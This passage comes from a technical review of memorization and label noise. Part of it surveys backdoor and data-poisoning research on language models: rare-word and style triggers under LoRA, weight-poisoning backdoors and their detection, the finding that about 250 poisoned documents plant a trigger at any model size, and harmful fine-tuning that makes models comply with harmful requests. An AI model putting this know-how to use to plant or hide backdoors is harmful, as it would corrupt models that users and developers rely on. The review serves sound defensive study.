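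Wu and colleagues also found that BERT learned the trigger faster than the main task, which seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues. But in their measurements, the error on planted examples fluctuated at first and then fell rapidly. A model might therefore start learning the trigger later but finish sooner, which would leave little time to stop training.

Ordinary LoRA protected Llama 2 better than it protected BERT against rare-word triggers, but worse against triggers based on sentence structure or writing style, so these results show no simple trend with model size. All these models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026 and were tested on classifying short texts, so the results are weak evidence about fine-tuning a current model to write text or act as an agent.

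### Backdoors already in the weights

Training only a small part of a model can also do harm. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse situation, in which the downloaded model already contains a backdoor and the fine-tuning data are clean. Fine-tuning every weight can make the model forget the backdoor, but keeping most weights frozen leaves most of the backdoor in place.

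With a fixed sentence as the trigger, fine-tuning all the weights of a LLaMA model reduced the attack success rate to 14.19%. The rate stayed close to 100% after LoRA or any of three methods that train only added prompt vectors. Among these restricted methods, training more parameters also seemed to help. On RoBERTa, the average attack success rate was 59% after one prompt method and 90% after a similar method with fewer trained parameters.

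However, fine-tuning every weight does not reliably stop trigger attacks. On BERT, these attacks still succeeded 68% to 78% of the time, depending on the trigger, compared with 79% to 100% with LoRA.

Zhao and colleagues used the backdoor's persistence to detect it. They fine-tuned a second copy of the suspect model on randomly assigned labels, using a restricted method. The copy's confidence drops on ordinary text but stays very high when the trigger is present, because the backdoor survives. The defender can then reject any input on which the copy is unusually confident. For a BERT model fine-tuned with LoRA, this cut the attack success rate for a rare-word trigger from 99.7% to 7.9% and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.0%. For a fixed-sentence trigger, it cut the rate from 100% to 17.8%, but accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.3% because the check also rejected some clean text.

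## Language models: size, noisy text and poisoned documents

Image classifiers in the noise experiments usually train on the same pictures dozens or hundreds of times. A large language model trains on most of its text only a few times and has much less spare capacity. A common rule for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on web text. After 100,000 steps its loss was 2.82, which means about four bits per token remained unpredictable to the model. Twenty such tokens hold about 80 of these bits, while Morris and colleagues measured storage of only 3.64 bits per parameter. A model trained by this rule would therefore have room for roughly a twentieth of the unpredictable detail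 in its text.

Language models are therefore too small to store all their training text, so it matters which text they store. Bad text also takes forms with no close match in image classification, such as gibberish, useless facts and planted documents. Most studies of model size measure how much ordinary text a model can repeat word for word, so they give only indirect evidence about how models memorize errors.

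### Speed of memorization and forgetting

In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorized if the model's most likely prediction was the actual next token. On a 103-million-token collection of Wikipedia articles, larger models needed fewer passes to memorize 90% of the text, even when all sizes used the same learning rate. Larger models also memorized more before they began to overfit (when their predictions on held-out text got worse).

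The one exception was models trained to fill in blanks instead of continuing a text. Among these, smaller models were quicker to reach low levels of memorization, up to about 60%, while larger models were quicker to reach 70% and above.

To measure forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues trained a model once on a batch of held-out text and then resumed training on the ordinary data. Accuracy on the batch fell quickly at first and then levelled off. It settled at a higher level in larger models, so they seemed to forget less. Showing the model the batch several times before resuming ordinary training raised this level by roughly a percentage point.

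Both results are partly due to better prediction. A larger model correctly guesses more words it has not memorized, and this measure, unlike the memorization score, does not subtract those guesses.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used a stricter test of memorization. They counted a passage as memorized only if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training, at sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They report that their results contradict the claim that larger models memorize faster, but they agree that larger models forget less.

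They explain the forgetting by splitting each change in a passage's loss into the effect of training on that passage and the effect of everything else. For memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data, other text and weight decay kept undoing the memorization, and the repeats restored it. Other text and weight decay did little to undo the memorization of passages that appeared five times or fewer. They also undid less of it in larger models, and in the largest, weight decay even slightly favoured memorization.

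A smaller model might therefore lose a repeated error sooner. The evidence is thin, though, because Eichin and colleagues followed only 32 passages of each kind and had to estimate part of the optimizer's state. They leave open whether their findings apply to noisy labels.

### How much more large models copy

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for one pass over a million sequences, then measured copying. They used 50-token prompts, as in the distillation experiments, and excluded sequences that a model could reproduce before fine-tuning.

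The memorized share grew as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83. Halving the model's size would therefore cut the memorized share by 24% to 44%. Shrinking the model from 14 billion parameters to 0.5 billion would cut the share to between a quarter and a sixteenth of its original value.

The type of text mattered much more. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters memorized 0.015% of sequences from general web pages but 4.6% of sequences from a collection of company emails, about 300 times the rate. Emails and chat logs contain many duplicates and templates, which probably explains much of the gap.

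Other recent measurements also show that larger models tend to memorize more. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that the memorization rate rises roughly with the logarithm of size in open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The rate also varies a lot between model families, and more capable models do not always memorize more. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compares Llama 2 models of different sizes on passages from books. The larger models gave the same passages much higher probability.

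*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) changed the training objective to push models towards memorization by an adjustable amount. The change had a stronger effect on larger models. Accuracy rose on examples seen in training and stayed stable on unseen ones, so the extra memorization did not visibly reduce general ability.

Shrinking a model reduces both copying and ability. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that 1-billion-parameter Llama models copied less than 3-billion-parameter models trained under the same conditions, but also did worse on other tasks.

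### Gibberish in the training text

Web pages contain strings of nonsense, often from decoding errors. Ru and colleagues imitated this by mixing random tokens into a corpus of 8 billion tokens until they made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on each mixture for the equivalent of at least about 20 passes.

Noise raised the loss on clean text only slightly, by 0.2% at 5% noise and by about 1% at 20% noise. Part of this increase occurred because the model trained on a smaller amount of clean text in the same number of steps.

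The model hardly learned the noise. A random token from GPT-2's vocabulary carries up to 15.6 bits, so the noise at the 20% level contained about 31 billion bits. At 3.64 bits per parameter, the model could store only about 450 million bits. Even at the 1% level, the noise contained nearly three times as many bits as the model could store, so the model could not have memorized all of it.

Ru and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for the small effect, which assumes that clean text and noise never share a context. The preceding tokens then distinguish noise from clean text, so a model can adjust its predictions on noise without changing them on clean text. Mislabeled pictures are harder to separate from clean data because the pictures themselves are ordinary.

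They also tested whether the noise had damaged the features the models learned. They froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its features for four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

When Ru and colleagues made the noise more regular by drawing 5% of the tokens from a narrow band of the vocabulary, the model learned the noise more easily and had a lower loss on clean text than with uniform noise. But accuracy on the four tasks fell to 69.8%. The drop disappeared when they replaced the linear classifier with a small two-layer network, so the model probably still held the information in a form that was harder for a linear classifier to use.

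These experiments provide little evidence about whether model size changes the effect of noise. In the larger GPT-2 model, 5% noise raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.83. Ru and colleagues trained the two sizes for different lengths of time, and a difference of 0.01 is too small to show which model the noise harmed more.

### Useless facts that look like useful ones

Low-quality text does far more damage when it resembles good text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2 models on made-up biographies that gave details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. In one set of experiments, only an eighth of the text described people the model was meant to learn about. The rest consisted of junk biographies drawn from 100 million other invented people, so many that most of them never appeared.

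The table compares how much the models stored about the useful people with how much they stored after 100 exposures to each useful fact and no junk.

| Exposures to each useful fact | With junk | With junk, useful text marked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Up to 20 times less | 2 times less |
| 300 | 3 times less | The same |
| 600 | 1.5 times less | – |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times less | – |

The junk slowed the models' learning of the useful facts. The models learned almost nothing about the people in the junk data, so the junk did not use up their capacity. More training made up for most of the loss, but 1,000 exposures with junk took 80 times as much training as 100 exposures without it. A smaller model would have no obvious advantage here, since lack of capacity did not cause the loss.

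When the junk repeated biographies of only 1,000 people, the models stored as many useful facts as they did without junk. They presumably learned those few biographies early and then needed little further adjustment.

The remedy in the last column was to put a special token at the start of every useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting a site's name, such as wikipedia.org, before each of its pages. The model learns which markers go with facts worth storing, so nobody has to tell it which sites are reliable. The biographies were artificial and the useful facts appeared at least 100 times, so the benefit may well differ on real web text.

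### Poisoned documents in pretraining

Unlike junk, a planted document teaches the model a simple rule that it can learn from few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many such documents are needed to teach a model the rule. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

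They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all. They judged an attack by how much the trigger raised the perplexity (a measure of how improbable text is) of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text.

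These results are discouraging for practitioners who hope a small model will resist poisoning. The smallest model had less than a twentieth of the largest model's parameters, yet it learned the backdoor from the same number of documents. Larger models were mostly trained on more clean text, but the experiment included two models of different sizes trained on similar amounts. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 24 billion tokens, double the usual amount for its size, and the 2-billion-parameter model on 20 billion, half the usual amount for its size. The attack was about as effective on both.

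The result fits the theory of Manoj and Blum, since a language model of any useful size has room for one extra rule.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued pretraining a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

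Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors learned in pretraining persist through the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The behaviours they tested were simple, and a more complicated one might take more examples, or a larger model, to learn.

### Harmful fine-tuning data

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models are more easily harmed by poisoned data. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight families released in 2023 and 2024. Each model trained for five passes on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful.

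They tested three behaviours separately: complying with harmful requests, expressing a hostile view of one politician, and writing insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. They scored each behaviour before and after fine-tuning and estimated how the change in score depended on the logarithm of model size. The middle column below converts their estimates to the effect of a tenfold increase in parameters, assuming they used natural logarithms and scores from 0 to 1.

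| Behaviour | Extra rise in score for ten times the parameters | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Hostile view of a politician | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in a given year | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The trend for insecure code could be due to chance. The other two trends are clearer but moderate, so replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one would reduce the harm without preventing it. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned only a small added part of each model, and that did not prevent the harm either.

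Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less of the harmful behaviour than smaller ones. A statistical check suggests this was probably not due to chance for harmful requests and political hostility. Bowen and colleagues think distillation may be responsible. Another possible explanation is that the smallest version was unusually vulnerable, since it did worse than other models of its size. When Gemma 2 was excluded, the tendency of larger models to learn more was statistically significant for all three behaviours after five passes.

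Earlier evidence on how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning was mixed. Bowen and colleagues describe 2023 tests by Wan and colleagues on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. One attack worked 40% of the time on the smallest model and almost always on the other two, while another affected the largest model least.

Souly and colleagues found that size made almost no difference, but they gave larger models more clean text, whereas Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same data. Souly and colleagues argue that the apparently conflicting results are compatible, because if extra clean text weakens an attack even slightly, larger models must be more susceptible, or they would have been affected less than smaller ones.

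This may not be the whole explanation, because their own fine-tuning tests found that clean data had very little effect. The studies also tested different behaviours. Producing gibberish after a trigger is easy to learn, and at 250 documents every size of model had learned it well, so larger models could hardly have been more affected. Bowen and colleagues used graded scores, small numbers of examples and models that already had safety training. They suggest that larger models may learn more from each example or lose their safety training more easily.

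### Choosing a model's size

The amount of computation available to a developer largely determines how big a model to train. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If the number of tokens is 20 times the number of parameters, the total computation grows with the square of the model's size, so ten times as much computation can train a model about three times as large.

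The cost of serving users, however, favors a smaller model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model half the size costs roughly half as much to run. A developer who expects heavy use may therefore train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

*Hubble* (2025), a set of open models built for research on memorization, shows how this choice affects ability. "Core" is a combined score on a set of standard tasks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

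| Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 100 billion | 0.7 × 10²¹ | 27.8 | 24.9 |
| 1.2 billion | 500 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 34.2 | 25.7 |
| 8.3 billion | 100 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 40.8 | 28.0 |
| 8.3 billion | 500 billion | 25 × 10²¹ | 50.0 | 53.9 |

Training the small model on five times as much text raised its Core score, but its MMLU score stayed at chance. The large model scored higher on both with a fifth of the text, but it took about 40% more computation to train and would cost about seven times as much to run.

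Some ways of making a model more efficient to run barely reduce how much it can store, so an efficient model can still have plenty of room to memorize. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one that used 8.8% of its parameters per token, and after long training it stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary model. Converting trained weights to 8-bit integers did not reduce storage capacity, but converting them to 4-bit integers cut it by more than half.

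### Cleaning the text

Filtering and deduplication remove bad text before training. The web corpus that Ru and colleagues used had already been filtered several times to remove duplicates, text in other languages and low-quality pages. They note that cleaning is often incomplete because it takes a lot of computation at web scale. Their results suggest that a little leftover gibberish does not matter much, but Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies suggest that plausible but useless text deserves more attention.

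Deduplication removes repeated copies of the same text. The findings of Eichin and colleagues help explain why this reduces memorization. Without the repeats, training on other text gradually erases many memorized passages. Deduplication is less effective against rare passages that stay in the model after a few exposures. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* reports that the total number of memorized sequences has still risen, because changes in architecture and training have offset the gains from cleaning the data.

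Poisoned documents are harder to target because there are so few of them. In the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, about one training token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document. A filter could miss some of these documents and still stop the attack, since removing 150 of the 250 would have left 100, and the attack failed with that number in their tests. But an attacker could plant more, and a developer would not know how many to expect.

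Before fine-tuning a model, a developer can look for the text it is most likely to memorize. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith trained a classifier to predict which sequences a model would memorize, using measurements from the untuned model. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the 1% of web sequences with the highest predicted risk included 95% of those it went on to memorize. For chat logs, the figure was only 7%. When the researchers removed the riskiest 1%, 5% or 10% of sequences and fine-tuned a Qwen model again, it memorized substantially less and lost almost no ability.

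The remedies in these experiments change the data, not the model's size. The experiments do not show whether any developer has made a production model smaller to limit memorization. Developers may choose a small model because of budget or serving cost alone, so small size by itself is not evidence that they meant to limit memorization.

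## Comparisons with training methods that keep the network large

Practitioners can keep a large network from memorizing wrong labels without removing any weights. They can end training sooner, change the loss, or stop relying on labels that look wrong. Most of these methods make use of early learning, the phase in which a network fits mostly correct labels. On noisy benchmarks they have usually raised accuracy by much more than shrinking the network has, though researchers have rarely tested the two approaches under the same conditions.

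### Early stopping and its guarantee

In early stopping, the practitioner measures accuracy on held-out validation examples after every pass through the data and keeps the weights from the best pass. When Cheng and colleagues changed 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels, ordinary training reached 61.29% test accuracy at its best pass but only 32.83% at its last. They picked the best pass using the test set, so choosing it on validation data would probably give slightly lower accuracy.

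Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved that stopping early can remove the effect of wrong labels completely. In their model, the inputs form K tight clusters of similar size, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same true class. The classes are numbers between −1 and 1, at least δ apart. The network has one hidden layer, and gradient descent adjusts that layer's weights to reduce the squared error. If the network is wide enough, the clusters are tight enough, and the share of wrong labels in every cluster is at most δ/8, then with high probability the network gives the true class for every input near a cluster centre after

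$$T = c\,\frac{\lVert C\rVert^2}{\lambda(C)}$$

steps. This includes the mislabelled training examples. Here c is a constant, C is the matrix of cluster centres, ‖C‖ is its largest singular value, and λ(C) measures how easily the network can tell the centres apart.

The proof relies on inputs within a cluster being so similar that they all push the weights in nearly the same direction, so the correctly labeled majority determines the early steps. To fit a wrong label, the network must give very different outputs to two nearly identical inputs. A second theorem shows that if the inputs are a distance ε apart, the weights must move a distance of order δ/ε from their starting values, which takes many more steps. The width the network needs depends on the number of clusters, not the number of examples, and the theorem sets no upper limit on width.

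The theorem covers fewer label errors than networks tolerate in practice. With two classes at −1 and 1, up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster can be wrong, but with ten evenly spaced classes the limit is below 3%. On MNIST, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak replaced half of the labels with random ones, which left about 45% wrong. A network with 4.8 million parameters, stopped early, still gave nearly all the training digits their true labels. The theorem also doesn't help with rare examples, because in a cluster of three pictures a limit of one quarter allows no wrong labels.

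Nobody knows λ(C) for a collection of photographs, so practitioners have to choose the stopping point using validation labels. A single stopping point may also be too early for difficult correct examples, and Cheng and colleagues warn that stopping early can underfit clean data.

More recent evidence confirms that the early phase can last for many passes. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 after redrawing 25% or 50% of the labels. After 50 passes, the network predicted the wrong label for only 7% to 11% of the mislabelled training pictures they checked, and the original label for 71% to 79%. The errors had still affected the network, because a measure of loops in the pattern of its internal activations was 29% to 37% higher for mislabelled pictures than for correctly labelled ones. No difference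 had been detectable after ten passes.

### Reducing the influence of labels the network rejects

Ordinary cross-entropy gives an example the loss −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the given label. Generalized cross-entropy (GCE), which Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu introduced in 2018, uses

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

As q approaches zero, the GCE loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is proportional to the mean absolute error. GCE multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by p^q.

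A network might give one example's label a probability of 0.01, perhaps because the label is wrong, and another's a probability of 0.9. Under cross-entropy, the gradients with respect to the given label's score have magnitudes of 0.99 and 0.10, so the first example has about ten times as much influence as the second. Under GCE with q = 0.7, the magnitudes are about 0.04 and 0.09, so the first has less than half as much influence as the second.

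GCE needs no estimate of the noise rate, but a practitioner has to choose q. A correct label on an unusual picture also starts with a low p, so GCE slows the learning of rare examples too. The problem is worst at q = 1, where GCE becomes the mean absolute error, which Cheng and colleagues describe as prone to severe underfitting. GCE also handles consistent errors poorly, because a network soon gives them a high probability. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, GCE raised accuracy from 81.88% to 87.13% at 40% symmetric noise but lowered it from 80.11% to 76.74% at 40% asymmetric noise.

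### Holding the network to its early predictions

Early-learning regularization (ELR) lets training continue after the early phase. For each training example, Liu and colleagues keep a running average t of the network's predicted probabilities p, which they call the target:

$$t \leftarrow \beta t+(1-\beta)p$$

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the target changes. The loss for an example with label y is then

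$$-\ln p_y+\lambda\ln\left(1-\sum_c p_c t_c\right)$$

The sum is close to 1 when the prediction and the target both strongly favour the same class. The second term is then very negative, so the loss is lower when the network's predictions stay close to its earlier ones.

Suppose there are two classes and a picture of a cat is labeled "dog". The network currently gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, and ELR's target gives it 0.9. Cross-entropy pushes the score for "cat" down with a strength of 0.70, while the ELR term pushes it up with a strength of 0.49λ. With λ = 3, a value that Xue and colleagues used, the net upward push is 0.78, so training on this picture raises the score for "cat" despite the wrong label.

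ELR also keeps correctly labelled examples influencing training after the network has learned them. For a correctly labelled cat with a prediction of 0.99 and a target of 0.95, the push from cross-entropy has shrunk to 0.01, but the ELR term adds 0.45. Liu and colleagues also considered penalizing any difference between prediction and target, but this led the network to overfit the targets.

ELR can be used without knowing the noise rate. Liu and colleagues chose its settings using validation sets and found that the results were not very sensitive to them. ELR does, however, depend on its targets being mostly correct before memorization begins. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 53.82% to 73.86% at 80% symmetric noise, and from 80.11% to 90.12% at 40% asymmetric noise.

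A stronger version, ELR+, averages the network's weights over training, uses two networks that set each other's targets, and trains on blended pairs of pictures (mixup). At 80% noise, these additions together raised accuracy from 72.54% to 88.62%. Much of the improvement at high noise therefore came from general training techniques rather than the ELR term.

### Sorting examples with DivideMix

Sample selection uses early learning to guess which labels are wrong. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, train two networks as follows:

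1. Both networks train briefly on all the labels, for 10 passes on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.
2. Before each further pass, each network computes its loss on every example. The method fits two overlapping bell curves to these losses, one for low values and one for high values. The probability w that an example belongs to the low-loss curve serves as the probability that its label is correct.
3. Examples with w of at least 0.5 keep their labels. The others lose their labels but stay in the training set as unlabelled pictures. Each network trains on the division that the other one made.
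4. For a labelled picture, the method replaces the label y with wy + (1 − w)p, where p is the network's own prediction. For an unlabelled picture, it averages the predictions of both networks. It then squares the resulting probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which makes them more decisive.
5. The networks train on blends of these pictures and their new labels.

For example, suppose a picture is labeled "dog", w is 0.8, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. Step 4 first gives "dog" 0.82, then squares and rescales the probabilities, which raises this to about 0.95, so the result stays close to the original label. If w were below 0.5, the method would ignore the label and use the networks' guess.

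The second network is there to prevent errors from reinforcing themselves. If a single network accepted a wrong label and trained on it, its loss on that example would fall, and it would accept the label again on the next pass. Two networks with different starting weights make different mistakes, so they can correct each other's.

The loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda_u L_{\text{unlabelled}}+L_{\text{balance}}$$

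The last part stops the networks from assigning every picture to one class, which can otherwise happen at high noise. Li, Socher and Hoi chose λᵤ from 0, 25, 50 and 150 using a small validation set, and raised the threshold in step 3 from 0.5 to 0.6 at 90% noise. The method estimates the share of wrong labels itself, but some knowledge of the noise still helps in choosing these settings.

Sorting by loss works less well for asymmetric noise. The networks quickly fit consistent errors in the first step and become overconfident, so most losses are near zero and the two groups are hard to separate. Li, Socher and Hoi deal with this by penalizing confident predictions during that step. Liu and colleagues raise the more general concern that sample selection tends to pick easy examples, which may not be varied enough for the network to generalize to new data.

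### Adding parameters to absorb the errors

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, do the opposite of shrinking the network. Their method, sparse over-parameterization (SOP), gives every training example its own adjustable correction s, and trains the network so that its prediction plus the correction matches the label:

$$f(x_i)+s_i\approx y_i,\qquad s_i=u_i^2\,y_i-v_i^2\,(1-y_i)$$

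The label y is a list with 1 for the given class and 0 for the others, and the squares and products apply to each entry separately. If a cat is labeled "dog", the network can keep predicting "cat", because the correction can add 1 to "dog" and subtract 1 from "cat". After training, the network makes predictions without the corrections.

The squares keep the network from fitting every label itself, including the wrong ones, and leaving the corrections at zero. All the entries of u and v start at around 10⁻⁸, and in a simplified linear version of the method, each training step multiplies an entry by a factor that depends on the remaining gap between output and label. An entry has to double about 27 times to get from 10⁻⁸ to 1. The network closes the gap for a correct label before this happens, but the gap for a wrong label persists, so the correction eventually grows large enough to absorb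 the error. *Coordinated Sparse Recovery of Label Noise* (2024) describes SOP as using what the network learns early in training to estimate the errors, and then using those estimates to limit overfitting. A correct label on an unusual picture could also leave a lasting gap, which the correction might absorb by mistake.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues proved that the linear version separates the errors from the pattern exactly if

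$$k^2 r<\frac{N}{4\mu}$$

where k is the number of wrong labels among N examples, r is the number of independent patterns the model can express, and μ, which is at least 1, is higher when those patterns are concentrated on a few examples. With 50,000 examples, r = 10 and μ = 1, this allows only 35 wrong labels. The theorem therefore explains the mechanism but covers far less noise than the experiments.

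In those experiments, networks trained with SOP mostly did not learn the wrong labels. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, an 18-layer network finished training with about 80% accuracy on the given labels, and when 40% were random, it finished with about 60%. Its test accuracy did not drop towards the end of training. With a 34-layer network, SOP reached 90.09% test accuracy at 40% noise, compared with 82.65% for ordinary training. But the method assumes errors are sparse, and at 80% noise it reached 68.32%, below the 73.86% reported for ELR.

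The corrections also take memory. Each training example has one entry per class that can affect the result. That makes 500,000 entries for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and would make about 1.3 billion for the full ImageNet training set, which has 1,000.

### Restricting the function instead of the architecture

Cheng and colleagues' bound favours lower capacity at high noise, but they keep the architecture and restrict which functions training can reach. They don't recommend a smaller network, because designing one with the best capacity for a given task takes "formidable effort".

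Their restriction comes from self-supervised learning, which trains on pictures without using labels. It teaches the network to give similar lists of features to altered versions of the same picture, and different features to different pictures. Wrong labels cannot affect this part of the training directly. Cheng and colleagues then require pictures with similar features to get similar predictions. For two pictures i and j with self-supervised features h and class predictions g, the penalty is

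$$d\left(\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert}{m_h},\;\frac{\lVert g_i-g_j\rVert}{m_g}\right)$$

where d measures the difference between the two numbers, and m_h and m_g are the average distances within the batch. If two cats have similar features but one has the label "dog", fitting both labels makes their predictions very different and the penalty large.

The benefit depends on how well the features separate the classes. For two equally common classes with a noise rate of e, and under several simplifying assumptions, including that the network fits all the correct labels, Cheng and colleagues derive an error of

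$$e\left(\frac12-\frac{1}{2+\Delta}\right)$$

Here Δ is eight times the spread of the features within a class, divided by the squared distance between the class averages. The error is zero when the classes are perfectly separated (Δ = 0) and e/2 when the features are useless (Δ = ∞). At 40% noise and Δ = 2, the error is 10%.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for networks trained from scratch. Each cell gives test accuracy at the best pass, then at the last.

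| Method | 60% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.29 / 32.83 | 38.46 / 15.05 | 67.28 / 56.60 |
| With the regularizer | 69.02 / 65.13 | 61.94 / 56.78 | 73.38 / 58.51 |
| GCE | 72.56 / 62.84 | 40.71 / 20.53 | 69.19 / 53.24 |
| GCE with the regularizer | 72.61 / 68.38 | 63.63 / 63.05 | 69.79 / 61.32 |
| ELR | 72.56 / 71.58 | 42.76 / 23.57 | 86.65 / 85.27 |
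| ELR with the regularizer | 76.95 / 75.98 | 63.40 / 57.45 | 88.62 / 87.92 |

At 60% noise, the regularizer nearly eliminated the late drop in accuracy seen in ordinary training. At 80% noise, it also raised the best accuracy by more than 23 points, so it helped the network both learn the classes and avoid the later drop. In an additional test, self-supervised training without the regularizer did not prevent overfitting.

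With asymmetric noise, most of the regularizer's benefit had disappeared by the last pass, when it was only about two points ahead of ordinary training. Adding the regularizer to peer loss, another robust loss function, lowered final accuracy from 76.07% to 73.26% at 60% symmetric noise.

### Freezing a pretrained encoder

Cheng and colleagues also tried limiting trained capacity directly. They trained a 34-layer ResNet on the CIFAR-10 images without labels for 1,000 passes, froze its encoder (everything except the final layer), and trained only a linear classifier on the noisy labels. The classifiers' accuracy at their best pass was 91.06% at 20% noise, 90.73% at 40%, 90.20% at 60% and 88.24% at 80%. A second self-supervised training method gave almost the same results.

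The classifier may resist the errors because it has too few parameters to store them. A ResNet of this kind turns each picture into 512 features, so a linear classifier for ten classes has 5,130 trained parameters. At 3.64 bits each, the higher of the two measured storage rates, they could hold about 19,000 bits, while storing the errors at 80% noise would take about 163,000. The classifier is very small, but it depends on a large frozen encoder for its features. The encoder must also have learned those features without the wrong labels, since Feldman and Zhang found that freezing layers already trained on the labels did little to prevent memorization.

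Freezing alone does not explain the 50-point lead over training from scratch at 80% noise, because the encoder also had 1,000 additional passes of training. A fairer comparison starts from the same pretrained encoder and either freezes it or lets it change. Cheng and colleagues found that freezing helped at high symmetric noise but hurt at low noise, when the labels could still improve the features. The noise level at which freezing began to help was lowest for a dataset of dogs and cats with 12,500 pictures per class, and highest for CIFAR-100, which has 500 per class. They attribute this to the encoder learning better features when it has more pictures of each class.

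Freezing the encoder also hurt when the noise was asymmetric, and when the chance of an error depended on the picture. Consistent errors can shift the boundary between two classes, and even a linear classifier has enough capacity for that. When errors depended on the picture, discarding examples until all labels were equally common helped considerably, whether or not the encoder was frozen.

### Which comparisons are like for like

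Comparing accuracy figures from different papers can be misleading, even when the dataset and noise percentage are the same. At "80% symmetric noise" on CIFAR-10, published accuracies for ordinary training range from 38% (Cheng and colleagues) to 66% (one comparison by Liu, Zhu and colleagues). Two robust methods from different papers could easily differ by ten points for reasons unrelated to the methods.

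ELR reached 73.86% accuracy in its own paper but only 42.76% in the tests of Cheng and colleagues. Different conventions for symmetric noise may help explain the gap, though the training settings also differed. Under the convention that Liu and colleagues and Li, Socher and Hoi use, 80% noise leaves 72% of the labels wrong, while in the tests of Cheng and colleagues the full 80% are wrong. By the formula for the effective number of clean examples, the first case is equivalent to 2,000 clean examples and the second to 617.

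Matching the actual share of wrong labels can change which method ranks higher. The closer match for the frozen encoder's 88.24% is DivideMix's result at a nominal 90% noise, where 81% of labels are wrong and DivideMix reached 76.0%. Using DivideMix's 93.2% at a nominal 80% instead would reverse the ranking. At 20% noise, DivideMix was ahead with 96.1% against 91.06%. The methods also differ in network and pretraining, so these results suggest only that the frozen encoder is most useful when noise is very high.

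Results also depend on which pass through the training data a paper reports. Many papers give the highest test accuracy from any pass, but Liu and colleagues chose the pass for ELR+ with a separate validation set. When they also reported the highest test accuracy, ELR+'s results on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.3 to 3.5 points, which put it ahead of DivideMix at three of the four levels of symmetric noise.

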